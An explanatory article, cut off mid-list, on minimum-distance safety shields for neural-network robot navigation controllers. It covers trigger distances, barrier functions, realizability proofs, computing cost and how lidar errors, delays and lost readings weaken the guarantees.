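# Minimum-distance safety rules for learned robot navigation when sensors fail

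## What does a distance rule add to a learned robot controller?

A minimum-distance safety rule forbids any command that would take a robot closer to an obstacle than a fixed clearance, often written d_min. Engineers add such rules to robots steered by a neural network. The network has learned to drive from examples or by trial and error, and no one can be certain how it will respond to a scene unlike those in its training. The rule is short and applies to every command, whatever the network computes. Related mechanisms protect aircraft, spacecraft and road vehicles, sometimes with a human pilot instead of a network.

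### One control cycle

Suppose a small wheeled robot carries parcels along office corridors. It drives at up to 0.5 m/s, its owner has set d_min at 0.3 m, and it repeats the same cycle ten times a second.

The sensors first take a reading. This robot has a camera and a lidar, which measures distances by sending out laser light in many directions and timing the reflections. A perception module, usually a neural network, uses the raw data to estimate the positions of the robot and the obstacles, such as a cardboard box 0.9 m ahead and a little to the left. The learned navigation policy, another trained network, takes this estimate and the direction of the goal and outputs a command with a forward speed and a rate of turn. The shield, located between the policy and the motors, checks the command against the distance rule and either passes it on or replaces it with another, such as braking. The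 motors carry out the resulting command, the robot moves at most 5 cm, and the sensors take the next reading.

Real systems differ in how they separate perception from control. In *Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2023) feed lidar distances directly into the policy, with no perception module in between. Other policies turn a camera image into a short path for the robot to follow without ever computing a distance. A shield added to such a policy still needs distances, so the system must measure or estimate them separately.

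### Why a good record in training is not enough

A policy of this kind is usually trained by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, mostly in simulation, and training adjusts it to increase a numerical reward. In imitation learning, it learns to copy an expert's recorded drives. Both methods produce a network that does well on average in the situations it met during training, but this doesn't guarantee that it will do well in others.

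*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that experts rarely get close to obstacles, so their recorded drives contain few examples of how to get away from one. A small error can then put the robot in a position that the training data barely cover, where its next error is likely to be larger.

Kim, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, measured how far real robots travelled before colliding when steered by NoMaD, a published policy that uses only camera images. The robots explored a pen of 3.5 by 2.8 m containing ten plastic boxes of a kind absent from the policy's training. Over 20 trials on each of three wheeled robots, the average distance before the first collision was 2.0 m, 1.4 m and 2.9 m, or about 7 to 15 seconds of driving at their top speed of 0.2 m/s. The pen was crowded, with ten boxes in under ten square metres, so these distances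 are a poor guide to performance in an ordinary corridor. An unfamiliar camera does not explain the early collisions, because the robot that averaged 2.0 m had the same camera set-up as the original policy.

More testing would find more of these failures without showing that none remain. Proving that none remain is also hard. According to *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (Anderson, 2023), neural networks are highly non-smooth, meaning a tiny change in the input can produce a quite different output, and they have too many dimensions for existing analysis tools to handle at scale.

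A designer can train the network to keep its distance by subtracting points from the reward for each unsafe action, or by defining a separate cost for such actions and searching for a policy whose expected cost stays under a limit. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) count these as two families of safe reinforcement learning, with shielding as another. Penalties and cost limits are soft constraints, which discourage unsafe behaviour during training but do not block bad commands from reaching the motors afterwards. A hard constraint applies to each action when the robot executes it.

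Angulo and colleagues tested a soft constraint by training two policies in simulation for a car-like robot among rectangular obstacles. One learned from the reward alone. The other also received a penalty equal to its speed whenever the lidar measured an obstacle within 0.5 m, and training weighed that penalty against the reward. The second policy kept further from obstacles on average but collided almost as often. Its average closest approach on successful runs was 0.67 m, compared with 0.61 m for the first policy, and it collided in 3.5% of validation tasks, compared with 3.75%. In about 2% of tasks it stopped abruptly and neither reached the goal nor hit anything. This is perhaps a harsh test of penalties in general, because the penalty applied to speed near obstacles and not to collisions themselves.

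### What makes the rule symbolic

People write a distance rule; training does not produce it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 m of each other. With the leader at (x_L, y_L) and the wingman at (x_W, y_W), the requirement reads

√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0.

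For the corridor robot, the distance rule is d − d_min ≥ 0, where d is the distance from the robot's hull to the nearest obstacle and d_min is the minimum allowed distance. Such a rule is symbolic in that its terms, unlike the weights of a neural network, are named quantities, each with a unit and a meaning. A person or a proof program can derive consequences from them.

A usable distance rule must also account for speed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but certainly will. The shield therefore acts at a trigger distance larger than d_min, which leaves the robot enough room to stop in time.

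Engineers can verify the rule and the code that applies it without having to verify the network, because the rule and its code form an ordinary program. Anderson makes this argument for shields. Hobbs and colleagues add that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat the work when the controller changes. A company could retrain the parcel robot's policy every week and keep the same shield. In *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026) argue that a rule can also improve accountability, because many current robots that run from camera to motor through one large network leave little room to state or audit what the robot must not do. They propose writing limits on speed and proximity in machine-readable form, so that software can check a plan against them before the robot moves. They give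 a worked example but do not test the proposal in an experiment.

The rule only governs distance, so a robot can satisfy it by staying parked and never doing its task. Hobbs and colleagues also warn against treating a safety mechanism as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

### Before the choice or after it

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which brought shielding to reinforcement learning, describes two places to put the shield. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. With the box close ahead, the list might contain "turn left", "turn right" and "stop" but not "forward". In post-shielding, the policy chooses freely and the shield corrects the choice if it is unsafe, as in the cycle above. Both versions aim for minimum interference, meaning that the shield leaves every safe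 action alone.

The shield's placement matters most while the network is still learning. Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the policy, which has learned something about which detour leads to the goal. It requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have such versions. Post-shielding is easier to attach because it only overwrites commands on their way to the motors, and it suits a policy that somebody else trained. During training, however, if the policy proposes "forward" and the shield substitutes "stop", a naive procedure scores "forward" by what happened after "stop". To avoid this, Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action that the robot carried out.

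*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) trains a four-legged robot's policy with a safety shield in place. The shield replaces an unsafe command with the closest one that meets the safety condition. Training evaluates the command the robot executed and accounts for how the shield changed it. When Cinun and Hu replaced that accounting with a cruder version that treats the command as unchanged, the success rate in a strongly altered simulated environment dropped from 61.4% to 6.2%. A policy trained with a shield therefore learns partly from the shield's changes, and handling those changes crudely in training can ruin the policy.

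### From run-time assurance to shielding

An early form of the idea was used to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. In the 1990s plant managers often refused to install improved control software because one bug could halt production. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented a solution, the Simplex architecture, which let engineers replace software on a running system and tolerated errors in the new part. They sorted a plant's conditions into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states that are neither. They defined the safety margin as the shortest distance between operational and mishap states, and illustrated it with the distance to the edge of a cliff. The clearance d_min is the same kind of margin.

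Sha later called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains it with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one is proven correct. The fast program can run first, and a short check shows whether its output is sorted. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program does the job. Control is harder because a checker often cannot determine whether a steering command is the right one, but it can determine whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, which is enough. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should stay within the range of flight that a second controller, based on the well-tried control laws of the 747, can keep stable.

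Engineers now call this pattern run-time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial on it with a May 2016 flight over Arizona, in which a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system that the US military had begun fitting less than two years earlier rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the main controller, and the system worked without any description of how he flew.

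The word "shield" came from chip design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed a component that watches the inputs and outputs of a hardware design too complex to verify and corrects an output only when it breaks a critical property. Two years later, Alshiekh and colleagues put a shield between a learning program and its environment. A Simplex system typically hands control to a backup controller, whereas their shield may change a single action and leave the policy in charge of the next. Both treat the policy as a black box. Early uses of shields in reinforcement learning were in computer games, and according to Könighofer and colleagues, uses in robotics and autonomous driving followed only recently. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) applies the older Simplex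 design to mobile robots, using it to guard a controller trained by imitation.

### An exact rule and a measured distance

The 1995 Simplex report assumes that the states of the plant are observable, which may be reasonable in a well-instrumented factory. Hobbs and colleagues likewise define their safety mechanism as a function of the desired command and the state of the system, and they caution that a guarantee lapses when the real machine departs far enough from its model. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a robot out of every state that the model marks as a collision, but it cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Similarly, a distance rule can compute d − d_min exactly, but any error in the d it receives from the lidar or the perception module carries into the result.

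The distance measurement also usually comes from the same sensor that the policy uses. In Cinun and Hu's robot, the policy and the shield both use the lidar, and the shield treats each valid lidar return as an obstacle. As described, a beam with no valid return adds no obstacle. Kim and colleagues' method for avoiding collisions bends the planned path away from nearby objects by a limited angle, and makes the robot rotate on the spot when the new heading is far from its current one. It enforces no minimum distance, but it still needs distance estimates, which a second network produces from the same image that the policy uses. The method lengthened the average drive before a collision to 21.7 m on one robot but only 4.6 m on another. Kim and colleagues link this difference to the cameras and the quality of the distance estimates they allow.

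If the box in the corridor is missing from the parcel robot's lidar data, the nearest obstacle ahead in that data is the wall four metres behind the box. The inequality then holds by a wide margin, so the shield passes the command for full speed.

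## How does the rule decide which actions to block?

Even if the lidar detects the box and every distance reaching the shield is correct, the shield must still determine how early to act and which command to send in place of the policy's.

### The trigger distance

Consider a robot driving straight at a stationary obstacle at speed v. Once the shield orders it to brake, a reaction time τ passes before the brakes take hold, and the robot covers a distance vτ. It then slows with a constant deceleration a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the robot covers another v²/(2a). To come to rest with the clearance d_min intact, it must start reacting at the trigger distance

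D = d_min + vτ + v²/(2a).

A faster version of the parcel robot, with v = 1 m/s, τ = 0.2 s, a = 1 m/s² and d_min = 0.3 m, has a trigger distance of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.0 m. With the other values unchanged, the trigger distance is 0.525 m at the original top speed of 0.5 m/s. At 2 m/s it is 2.7 m, because doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. The rule therefore makes the robot brake for a box 0.9 m ahead at 1 m/s but not at 0.5 m/s.

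In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) count sensor and actuator delays, the interval between readings and the computing time as part of the reaction time. They need only an upper bound on the total, but without one the control program might never run, and no distance would be safe.

The formula also assumes that the robot holds its speed while it reacts. If the policy may command an acceleration A, the robot could be moving at v + Aτ by the time the brakes take hold. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that a robot can safely accelerate for one more cycle if its distance to every stationary obstacle exceeds

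v²/(2a) + (A/a + 1)(Aτ²/2 + vτ).

With A = 0, this is the sum of the braking and reaction distances above. With A = 1 m/s², it is 0.94 m for the example robot, or 1.24 m with d_min added, so at 1.1 m from the box the robot may hold its speed but not increase it. Speed, delay and braking power are symbols in the proof, so it holds for any robot that fits the model.

A person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s raises the trigger distance much more, to 2.2 m, because the person covers 1.2 m while the robot takes 0.2 s to react and 1 s to brake. In general, an obstacle approaching at speed w adds w(τ + v/a) to the trigger distance.

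A person may still walk into the robot after it has stopped. Mitsch and colleagues use the term passive safety for the guarantee that the robot never hits anything while it is moving. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to stop far enough away for the other party to stop too. For a person who walks at 1 m/s, takes 0.5 s to react and slows down at 2 m/s², that distance is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 m, so a clearance of 0.3 m would be too small. Both guarantees assume a maximum speed for whatever is approaching, so neither covers a cyclist if the robot is set up for pedestrians.

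### Veto, simulation and barrier function

The simplest shield is a veto. In every cycle, it compares the measured distance with D. If the distance is greater than D, the shield passes the policy's command. Otherwise, it replaces the command with a fallback action, such as full braking.

A practical veto considers only obstacles on the robot's path, because one that counted obstacles in every direction would stop the robot for a wall running alongside it. The dynamic window algorithm, an established obstacle-avoidance method and the basis for Mitsch and colleagues' proofs, does this for curved paths. Each combination of forward speed and turn rate corresponds to a circular arc. The algorithm rejects any combination that would not let the robot stop before the nearest obstacle on its arc, and any that the motors cannot reach in the next short interval. If no combination is left, the robot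 stays on its previous arc and can brake safely along it, because the check in the previous cycle established that the arc had enough room for stopping.

A shield can also simulate each candidate command before allowing it. Suppose the example robot is 1.1 m from the box and can either hold its speed or speed up. The shield applies each command to a model of the robot for one reaction time, then simulates full braking to a stop. Holding speed covers 0.2 m and braking another 0.5 m, which leaves 0.4 m, so the command passes. Speeding up at 1 m/s² covers 0.22 m and raises the speed to 1.2 m/s. Braking then takes 0.72 m, which leaves 0.16 m. This is less than the minimum distance, so the shield rejects the command. From the commands that pass, the shield picks the one closest to the policy's choice. Simulation gives the same result as the formula here, and it also handles cases that have no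 short formula, such as a long robot whose rear corner swings out in a turn. However, it takes more computation and can allow or block the wrong commands if the model of the robot is inaccurate.

Both of these designs give a yes or no to each command. A control barrier function instead limits how fast the robot may approach. It is a function h of the robot's state that is non-negative when the robot is safe, in the simplest case h = d − d_min, and the controller must keep

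dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant chosen by the designer. The left side is the rate at which the spare distance changes. Far from an obstacle h is large and the robot may approach quickly; at h = 0 it may not approach at all. If the condition holds at every moment, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), where h(0) is its starting value, so a robot that starts safe stays safe.

For a robot driving straight at a stationary box, dh/dt is −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − d_min). With α = 1 per second and d_min = 0.3 m, the robot may drive at up to 1 m/s when it is 1.3 m from the box, 0.5 m/s at 0.8 m, and 0.1 m/s at 0.4 m. The robot therefore slows down gradually, whereas a veto would make it brake hard at a single threshold.

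When the policy's command breaks the condition, the shield looks for the nearest command that satisfies it. Writing u for the command and u_policy for the policy's proposal, it solves

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Suppose a robot that can move in any direction is 0.8 m from the box, and the policy proposes 0.8 m/s towards it and 0.6 m/s sideways. The condition limits the approach speed to 0.5 m/s. The shield therefore issues the nearest permitted command, which is 0.5 m/s towards the box and 0.6 m/s sideways, and the robot slides past. Each further obstacle adds an inequality, and a standard solver can handle the resulting problem in every cycle.

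This basic version assumes that the robot can change its speed as fast as the condition requires. At α = 1 the example robot must slow down at up to 1 m/s², the most its brakes can deliver. At α = 2 the condition would allow 1 m/s until the robot was 0.8 m from the box and would then require it to slow down at 2 m/s², more than its brakes can deliver. A designer can choose a smaller α or include the braking distance in the barrier function, as h = d − d_min − v²/(2a). With the second option, and ignoring reaction time, the condition at h = 0 requires at most full braking, so the robot can always meet it.

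### A safe action must remain available

The shield must block commands that would make a later violation unavoidable, as well as those that would immediately break the rule. Suppose it checks only where the robot will be in 0.2 s. The example robot is driving at 1 m/s, 0.9 m from the box, and needs 0.5 m to stop even without any reaction delay. If it braked now, it would stop 0.4 m from the box. The policy instead proposes holding speed, which takes the robot to 0.7 m. That is well outside d_min, so the shield passes the command. From 0.7 m, even full braking ends 0.2 m from the box, inside d_min, so every command now leads to a violation.

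A shield must keep the robot in states from which it can stay safe indefinitely. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), Corsi, Mallik and colleagues compute the set of these states with a standard procedure. They divide the possible positions and headings into small cells and start with every cell that satisfies the distance rule. A program then deletes each cell from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining cell. Each deletion can leave other cells without a safe action, so the program repeats this step until there are no more cells to delete. The shield then allows only actions that keep the robot in the remaining cells.

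Combining rules can create new dead ends. A robot heading for the gap between two boxes may be moving too fast to stop. The rule for the left box allows it to steer right and the rule for the right box allows it to steer left, but no action satisfies both rules. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues therefore keep only the actions that all the rules allow, then run the deletion procedure again to remove the new dead ends and the actions that lead into them.

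### Proving that an action always exists

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues already came with a guarantee that a safe action would be available, but only for a finite list of states and actions. A wheeled robot can choose any speed and turn rate within a range. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee to such continuous commands. They define a proper shield as one that returns an action satisfying the rules for every possible observation and every possible content of its memory. Such a shield exists only if the rules are realizable, meaning that

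for every observation o and every memory m, there is an action a that satisfies the rules.

Realizability is a stronger requirement than consistency. A set of rules is consistent if at least one observation and one action satisfy it together, even if no action satisfies it for other observations. A program tests realizability before the robot is deployed. It treats the observation and the memory as an opponent's moves, and the action as the shield's reply.

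Kim, Corsi and colleagues tried this on a simulated wheeled robot with 23 lidar beams, about 15 degrees apart. One rule forbids a right turn if any beam measures less than a threshold calculated for that beam, and a mirrored rule covers left turns. Other rules limit forward and backward movement to the free distance in that direction. To keep the robot from driving in circles, another rule forbids it to repeat a recent action in the same place. Places and actions are continuous, so the shield sorts them into cells and treats two actions in the same cell as identical.

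The rule against repetition can leave the robot with no permitted action. With a memory of 100 steps and only three action cells, the shield ran out of actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 cells it never ran out, but the realizability check showed that situations without a permitted action still exist, so a tester relying only on the episodes might have wrongly declared that setting safe. These situations probably exist because 100 remembered steps are enough to rule out all 30 cells in one place, even if a robot rarely repeats itself that often. A setting with 13 remembered steps and 30 cells passed the check, and the later experiments used it.

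When the policy proposes a forbidden action, this shield runs an optimiser to find the permitted action with the most similar turn rate. If the optimiser does not finish within its time limit, a solver supplies any permitted action, which may not suit the task. The realizability check guarantees that a permitted action exists, but does not limit how long the solver takes to find it. Kim, Corsi and colleagues list real-time operation as an open problem.

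The proof assumes that the part of the robot's motion that matters for safety is known and deterministic, so the current state and the action determine the next state. The collision rules treat each command as a displacement, with no momentum carried between steps, so they don't account for braking distance. The proof also covers only beam readings, so it doesn't rule out collisions with an obstacle that fits between two beams. Kim, Corsi and colleagues attribute a few remaining collisions to such gaps. The check can also be too strict, because it includes combinations of readings that a shielded robot would never encounter.

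In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for a vehicle whose model includes speed and a minimum turning circle. They call a state safe if the vehicle can still reach its next waypoint at the right heading, so their rule does not concern obstacles, but the argument has the same form. One theorem shows that a safe action keeps the vehicle in a safe state, and another shows that every safe state short of the waypoint has a safe action. Together they guarantee safety for as long as the vehicle takes only safe actions. However, the second theorem guarantees only that an action is safe for some length of time, however short. In the model, the controller can intervene at any instant, but a real computer acts at fixed intervals, which may be longer than the action stays safe.

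The proof took several person-months, and the model it used was too simple for the real vehicle, a military off-road buggy. The safety net worked in a simple simulation, but the real vehicle responded to its controls more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one. Kopylov and colleagues retrained the neural network on a more realistic simulation and used it to drive the vehicle. They could not use the safety net there because its proof was still based on the simple model.

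### Stuck states

The robot can enter a stuck state, in which the shield allows no action, if nobody has proved that an allowed action always exists or if the world differs from the model. For example, suppose the barrier condition has α = 1 and a person is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s from 0.8 m away. The spare distance h is 0.5 m, so the gap may shrink at no more than 0.5 m/s, but the person is closing it at 1 m/s. The robot must therefore back away at 0.5 m/s or faster, and if a wall close behind it prevents this, no command satisfies the rule.

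The motors still need a command. A wheeled robot can stand still, which breaks the distance rule but preserves passive safety. Other machines may not have a safe default like this. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a collision.

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building could also become stuck because an obstacle comes into view too late. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues prevent this by treating everything outside the visible area as an obstacle. The robot may only take actions that would keep it safe if a wall stood just beyond the edge of its view. As the robot moves and finds that some of this space is free, the shield stops treating that space as an obstacle. The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles.

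A robot can also fail to make progress even when the rules permit some actions. In Kim, Corsi and colleagues' tests, the collision rules on their own turned some crashes into timeouts, because the robot swung back and forth in front of an obstacle until the episode ended. Adding the rule against repetition raised the success rate of two fully trained policies from 87% to 90%, a gain no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues also saw simulated robots stop making progress, although their shield kept them all safe.

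### The cost of checking every command

Evaluating a finished rule can take very little computation. Kopylov and colleagues' safety net, for example, is a set of inequalities that takes negligible time to compute. The shield needs more computation when it has to process many rules or work out a replacement action while the robot is moving.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this added computing time in two simulated tasks, each with a shield containing 1,000 logical formulas. The shield multiplied computing time by 31 to 40 in Particle World, where an agent crosses a simple two-dimensional area, and by 4.4 to 4.8 in Mapless Navigation, where a robot finds its way using only its own sensors. In Particle World, the shield replaced between 5% and 11% of the actions and approved the rest unchanged.

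The method switches the shield off wherever the policy is provably safe on its own. It first divides the range of possible inputs into regions and uses a sampling program to estimate where the policy always obeys the rules. Marabou, a tool that proves properties of neural networks, then checks the regions that look safe and marks as unsafe any in which it finds a counterexample. In Particle World this left about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, too many to search quickly, so another program merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, for which the shield runs unnecessarily. This takes time but doesn't reduce safety. The method can also compress the regions into a logical formula, but this slowed the system slightly and the timed version omits it. While the robot drives, the system checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe region and runs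 the shield only if it does.

This reduced the factor to between 13 and 21.5 in Particle World and between 1.5 and 3.6 in Mapless Navigation. Formal verification took about two hours per policy on a computing cluster. Corsi, Amir and colleagues skipped it for Mapless Navigation to save time, so the safety guarantee for the unshielded regions in that task is only probabilistic. Unlike an ordinary shield, this one also depends on the policy, so every retraining changes the map of safe regions and requires new verification.

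Testing alone would not have found these regions. In Particle World, the five best policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five.

Changing surroundings are harder to handle, because the shield needs a new set of safe actions whenever an obstacle comes into view. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues compute a small shield in advance for each cell that an obstacle might occupy, which took between 3 and 19 minutes depending on the fineness of the grid. As the robot drives, their program combines the shields for the occupied cells. This was up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch, but still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on a personal computer. Their model of the robot moves in steps of 0.1 s, so a real robot would often have to wait for its shield.

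Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation*, make the check fast enough by limiting how far ahead it predicts. Reachability analysis predicts a set of states that the robot might reach, instead of the single path that forward simulation predicts. In their system, a conventional planner lays out waypoints, and a neural network flies a simulated quadcopter towards a nearby target. Every 0.1 s, the program considers up to five targets on the line between two waypoints, starting with the one that makes the most progress. For each target, it predicts one second of flight as a chain of boxes, each containing a range of possible states. If time remains, it halves the step size and repeats the calculation, which shrinks the boxes. The program chooses the first target whose boxes touch no obstacle.

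On a Jetson Nano, a small computer suitable for robots, each choice took 8 ms on average with stationary obstacles and 11 ms with moving ones, and no choice missed the 100 ms deadline. Another method, which encloses all future states in one large circle, took 30.5 s on average to reach the goal among stationary obstacles, compared with 18.0 s for the boxes, because the circle ruled out many safe targets. With the boxes, none of the 1,000 flights among stationary obstacles failed. Among moving obstacles, 6.6% of flights failed, counting collisions, timeouts and flights in which no target was safe. Potteiger and colleagues call that last situation irrecoverable and leave it to outside intervention.

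The program is fast partly because it takes a shortcut that weakens the guarantee. It calculates the network's command only at the centre of each box, whereas a full analysis would work out every command the network might give for the states in the box. The real quadcopter could therefore leave the predicted boxes if the network's command is different near an edge. Potteiger and colleagues found in tests that the estimate follows the real motion reasonably well, but this doesn't prove that it always will. The prediction also ends after one second, whether or not the vehicle could stop by then. The wheeled robot in the earlier example needs 1.2 s to react and stop from 1 m/s, so a one-second check could approve a path that is clear for that second but leaves too little room to brake.

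## What happens when the rule is given a wrong distance?

The calculations so far use the true distance to the obstacle, but a shield only has a measured distance, which can be off by anything from a centimetre to the length of a corridor.

The robot in the earlier example drives at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 1 m/s². It needs 0.7 m to stop, so with a d_min of 0.3 m its trigger distance is 1.0 m.

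### A sensor that reads too far

Suppose the sensor over-reads by a constant 0.2 m, perhaps because the lidar sits 0.2 m behind the front bumper and nobody subtracted that length. The robot starts braking when the reading falls to 1.0 m, but the box is then only 0.8 m away. Stopping takes 0.7 m, so the robot comes to rest 0.1 m from the box. This breaks the rule, although the robot touches nothing and its log shows a clearance of 0.3 m.

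If the sensor over-reads by 0.4 m, the shield acts when the box is 0.6 m away. The robot covers 0.2 m while it reacts, which leaves 0.4 m for braking. Braking at 1 m/s² from a speed of 1 m/s, it hits the box at √(1² − 2 × 1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.45 m/s.

If there are no other errors, an over-reading of e leaves a clearance of d_min − e, so the robot hits the obstacle when e exceeds d_min. The impact speed is then √(2a(e − d_min)), which rises steeply at first. An over-reading of 0.31 m, one centimetre more than d_min, already causes an impact at 0.14 m/s. At 0.8 m, the robot brakes too late to slow down at all before impact.

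If the sensor over-reads the distance by 0.4 m, a control barrier function with α = 1 per second still lets the robot move at 0.1 m/s when it touches the box. Ignoring reaction time, the robot therefore hits the box at 0.1 m/s instead of 0.45 m/s.

An under-reading has the opposite effect. If the sensor reads 0.2 m short, the robot stops 0.5 m from the box, which does no harm. But a doorway that leaves 0.4 m on each side of the robot appears to leave 0.2 m, and the rule keeps the robot out of a gap it could safely pass through.

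### The condition behind the guarantee

Write E for the largest over-reading that the sensor ever produces. The guarantee then takes a conditional form:

if measured distance − true distance ≤ E at every moment, the clearance is at least d_min − E.

The shield acts when the reading reaches the trigger distance D, so the true distance is at least D − E. The robot travels D − d_min while stopping, which leaves at least d_min − E. To keep the full d_min, the shield would have to act when the reading reaches D + E.

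Guarantees based on simulation, barrier functions or machine-checked proofs also depend on such a condition, and the calculations in the earlier examples assumed that E was zero. Only measurements of the sensor can show whether the bound holds, because a proof establishes only what follows from it.

### Error sizes in published models

Several research groups have published degradation models, programs that add realistic faults to clean lidar data. Felix, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation*, apply faults of four severities to recorded scans and base the severity ranges on observation and sensor physics. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) fits its model to one real short-range lidar. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior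 Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, design theirs as a stress test for a simulated race car.

| Model | Range noise (standard deviation) | Lost data | Old data | False readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felix and colleagues | about 1–5 cm | 15–40% of points; 10–40° of the field of view | none | outliers |
| *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* | 2 cm | 1% of returns lost or corrupted; 5% lost at object edges | 10% chance of a frozen frame | 20% of edge readings mixed with the background |
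| Elgouhary and El-Wakeel | 5 cm | none | 200 ms delay; 30% of scans replaced by the last one | readings of 0.10 m in up to 40% of scans |

The three models are roughly similar in how they represent noise but differ widely in how they represent lost data. A model fitted to one clean sensor is little help in predicting how a dusty one will behave, and a stress test does not have to match any real sensor.

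If a rule computes distances from a stored map, any error in the robot's estimated position also makes those distances wrong. Felix and colleagues ran five mapping programs on degraded scans from an office. With one lidar, the average position error of one program, FASTER-LIO, rose from 0.19 m under light degradation to 4.06 m under extreme degradation. An error of 0.19 m would use up most of the example robot's 0.3 m, and an error of 4.06 m would make its rule useless. With another lidar, FASTER-LIO's average error stayed close to 0.1 m throughout.

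### Noise, delay and frozen scans

Random noise is the mildest of these failures. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cm, an error exceeds 0.3 m, or six standard deviations, about once in a billion readings. The shield also uses the shortest of many readings, so noise mostly makes it act early. With twenty beams on the box, the shortest reading is on average about 9 cm too short.

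When the robot is approaching something, a delayed reading always overstates the distance, which is the dangerous direction. A reading that is 200 ms old overstates it by 0.2 m at 1 m/s, and by 0.4 m if a person is also walking towards the robot at 1 m/s. A known delay belongs in the reaction time τ, so only delay that the designer left out of τ counts as an error. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, measured an average of 90 ms to read a scan from a low-cost lidar on a prototype wheelchair. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), a lidar typically delivers ten scans a second, so the newest scan can age by another 0.1 s before the next arrives.

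When a scan freezes, the delay in the reading keeps growing. If the data freeze when the box is 1.1 m away, the reading never falls to 1.0 m, and the robot drives into the box at full speed 1.1 s later. Under Elgouhary and El-Wakeel's settings, the probability that three scans in a row are all repeats is 0.3³, or 2.7%. At ten scans a second, three repeats add 0.3 m to the over-reading, which is equal to d_min.

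A timeout limits how long a robot can act on old sensor data. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* documents an open-source distance shield that stops or slows a robot when obstacle points appear in a zone around it. By default, the shield stops the robot after 2.0 s without new data, though the sample configuration allows a laser scanner only 0.2 s. Until then, it uses the last scan, corrected for the robot's own movement. This correction accounts for a box that was already in the scan, but not for a person who steps in front of the robot afterward. At 1 m/s, the robot travels 2 m before the default timeout stops it.

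Both the timeout and the correction depend on the scan's timestamp. The code in Nav2's *source.cpp* (2022) subtracts the timestamp from the current time and rejects the scan if the difference is too large. If a faulty driver keeps resending the same scan with new timestamps, the scan passes this test and the shield does not correct it.

### Lost readings and their encoding

A lidar beam may return nothing because the space ahead is open or because the sensor failed to detect an object. Chandra and colleagues counted the valid readings within 30° either side of the wheelchair's forward direction. On average, 77% were valid in clear conditions, 73% in water mist, 71% in dust and 59% with a film over the lidar's aperture. The comparison is rough because the objects and their distances differed between conditions. Since nearly a quarter of the readings were missing even in clear conditions, a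 shield that stopped for every missing reading would hardly let the chair move. If it ignored them all, it would treat directions blocked by the film as open space.

The software can respond differently to a lost reading and a clear path only if the data distinguish them. Suppose a box is 0.9 m ahead and its surface sends no light back to a lidar with a range of 8 m. If the lidar driver reports the lost reading as "maximum range", the rule gives 8 − 0.3 = 7.7 m of spare distance, and the software allows the full-speed command. If the driver reports "invalid", the software has no distance to put into the rule and can stop the robot.

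Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements* sets a convention for ROS, a software framework that many robots use. It assigns three special values that ordinary floating-point numbers already provide:

- minus infinity for an object too close to measure
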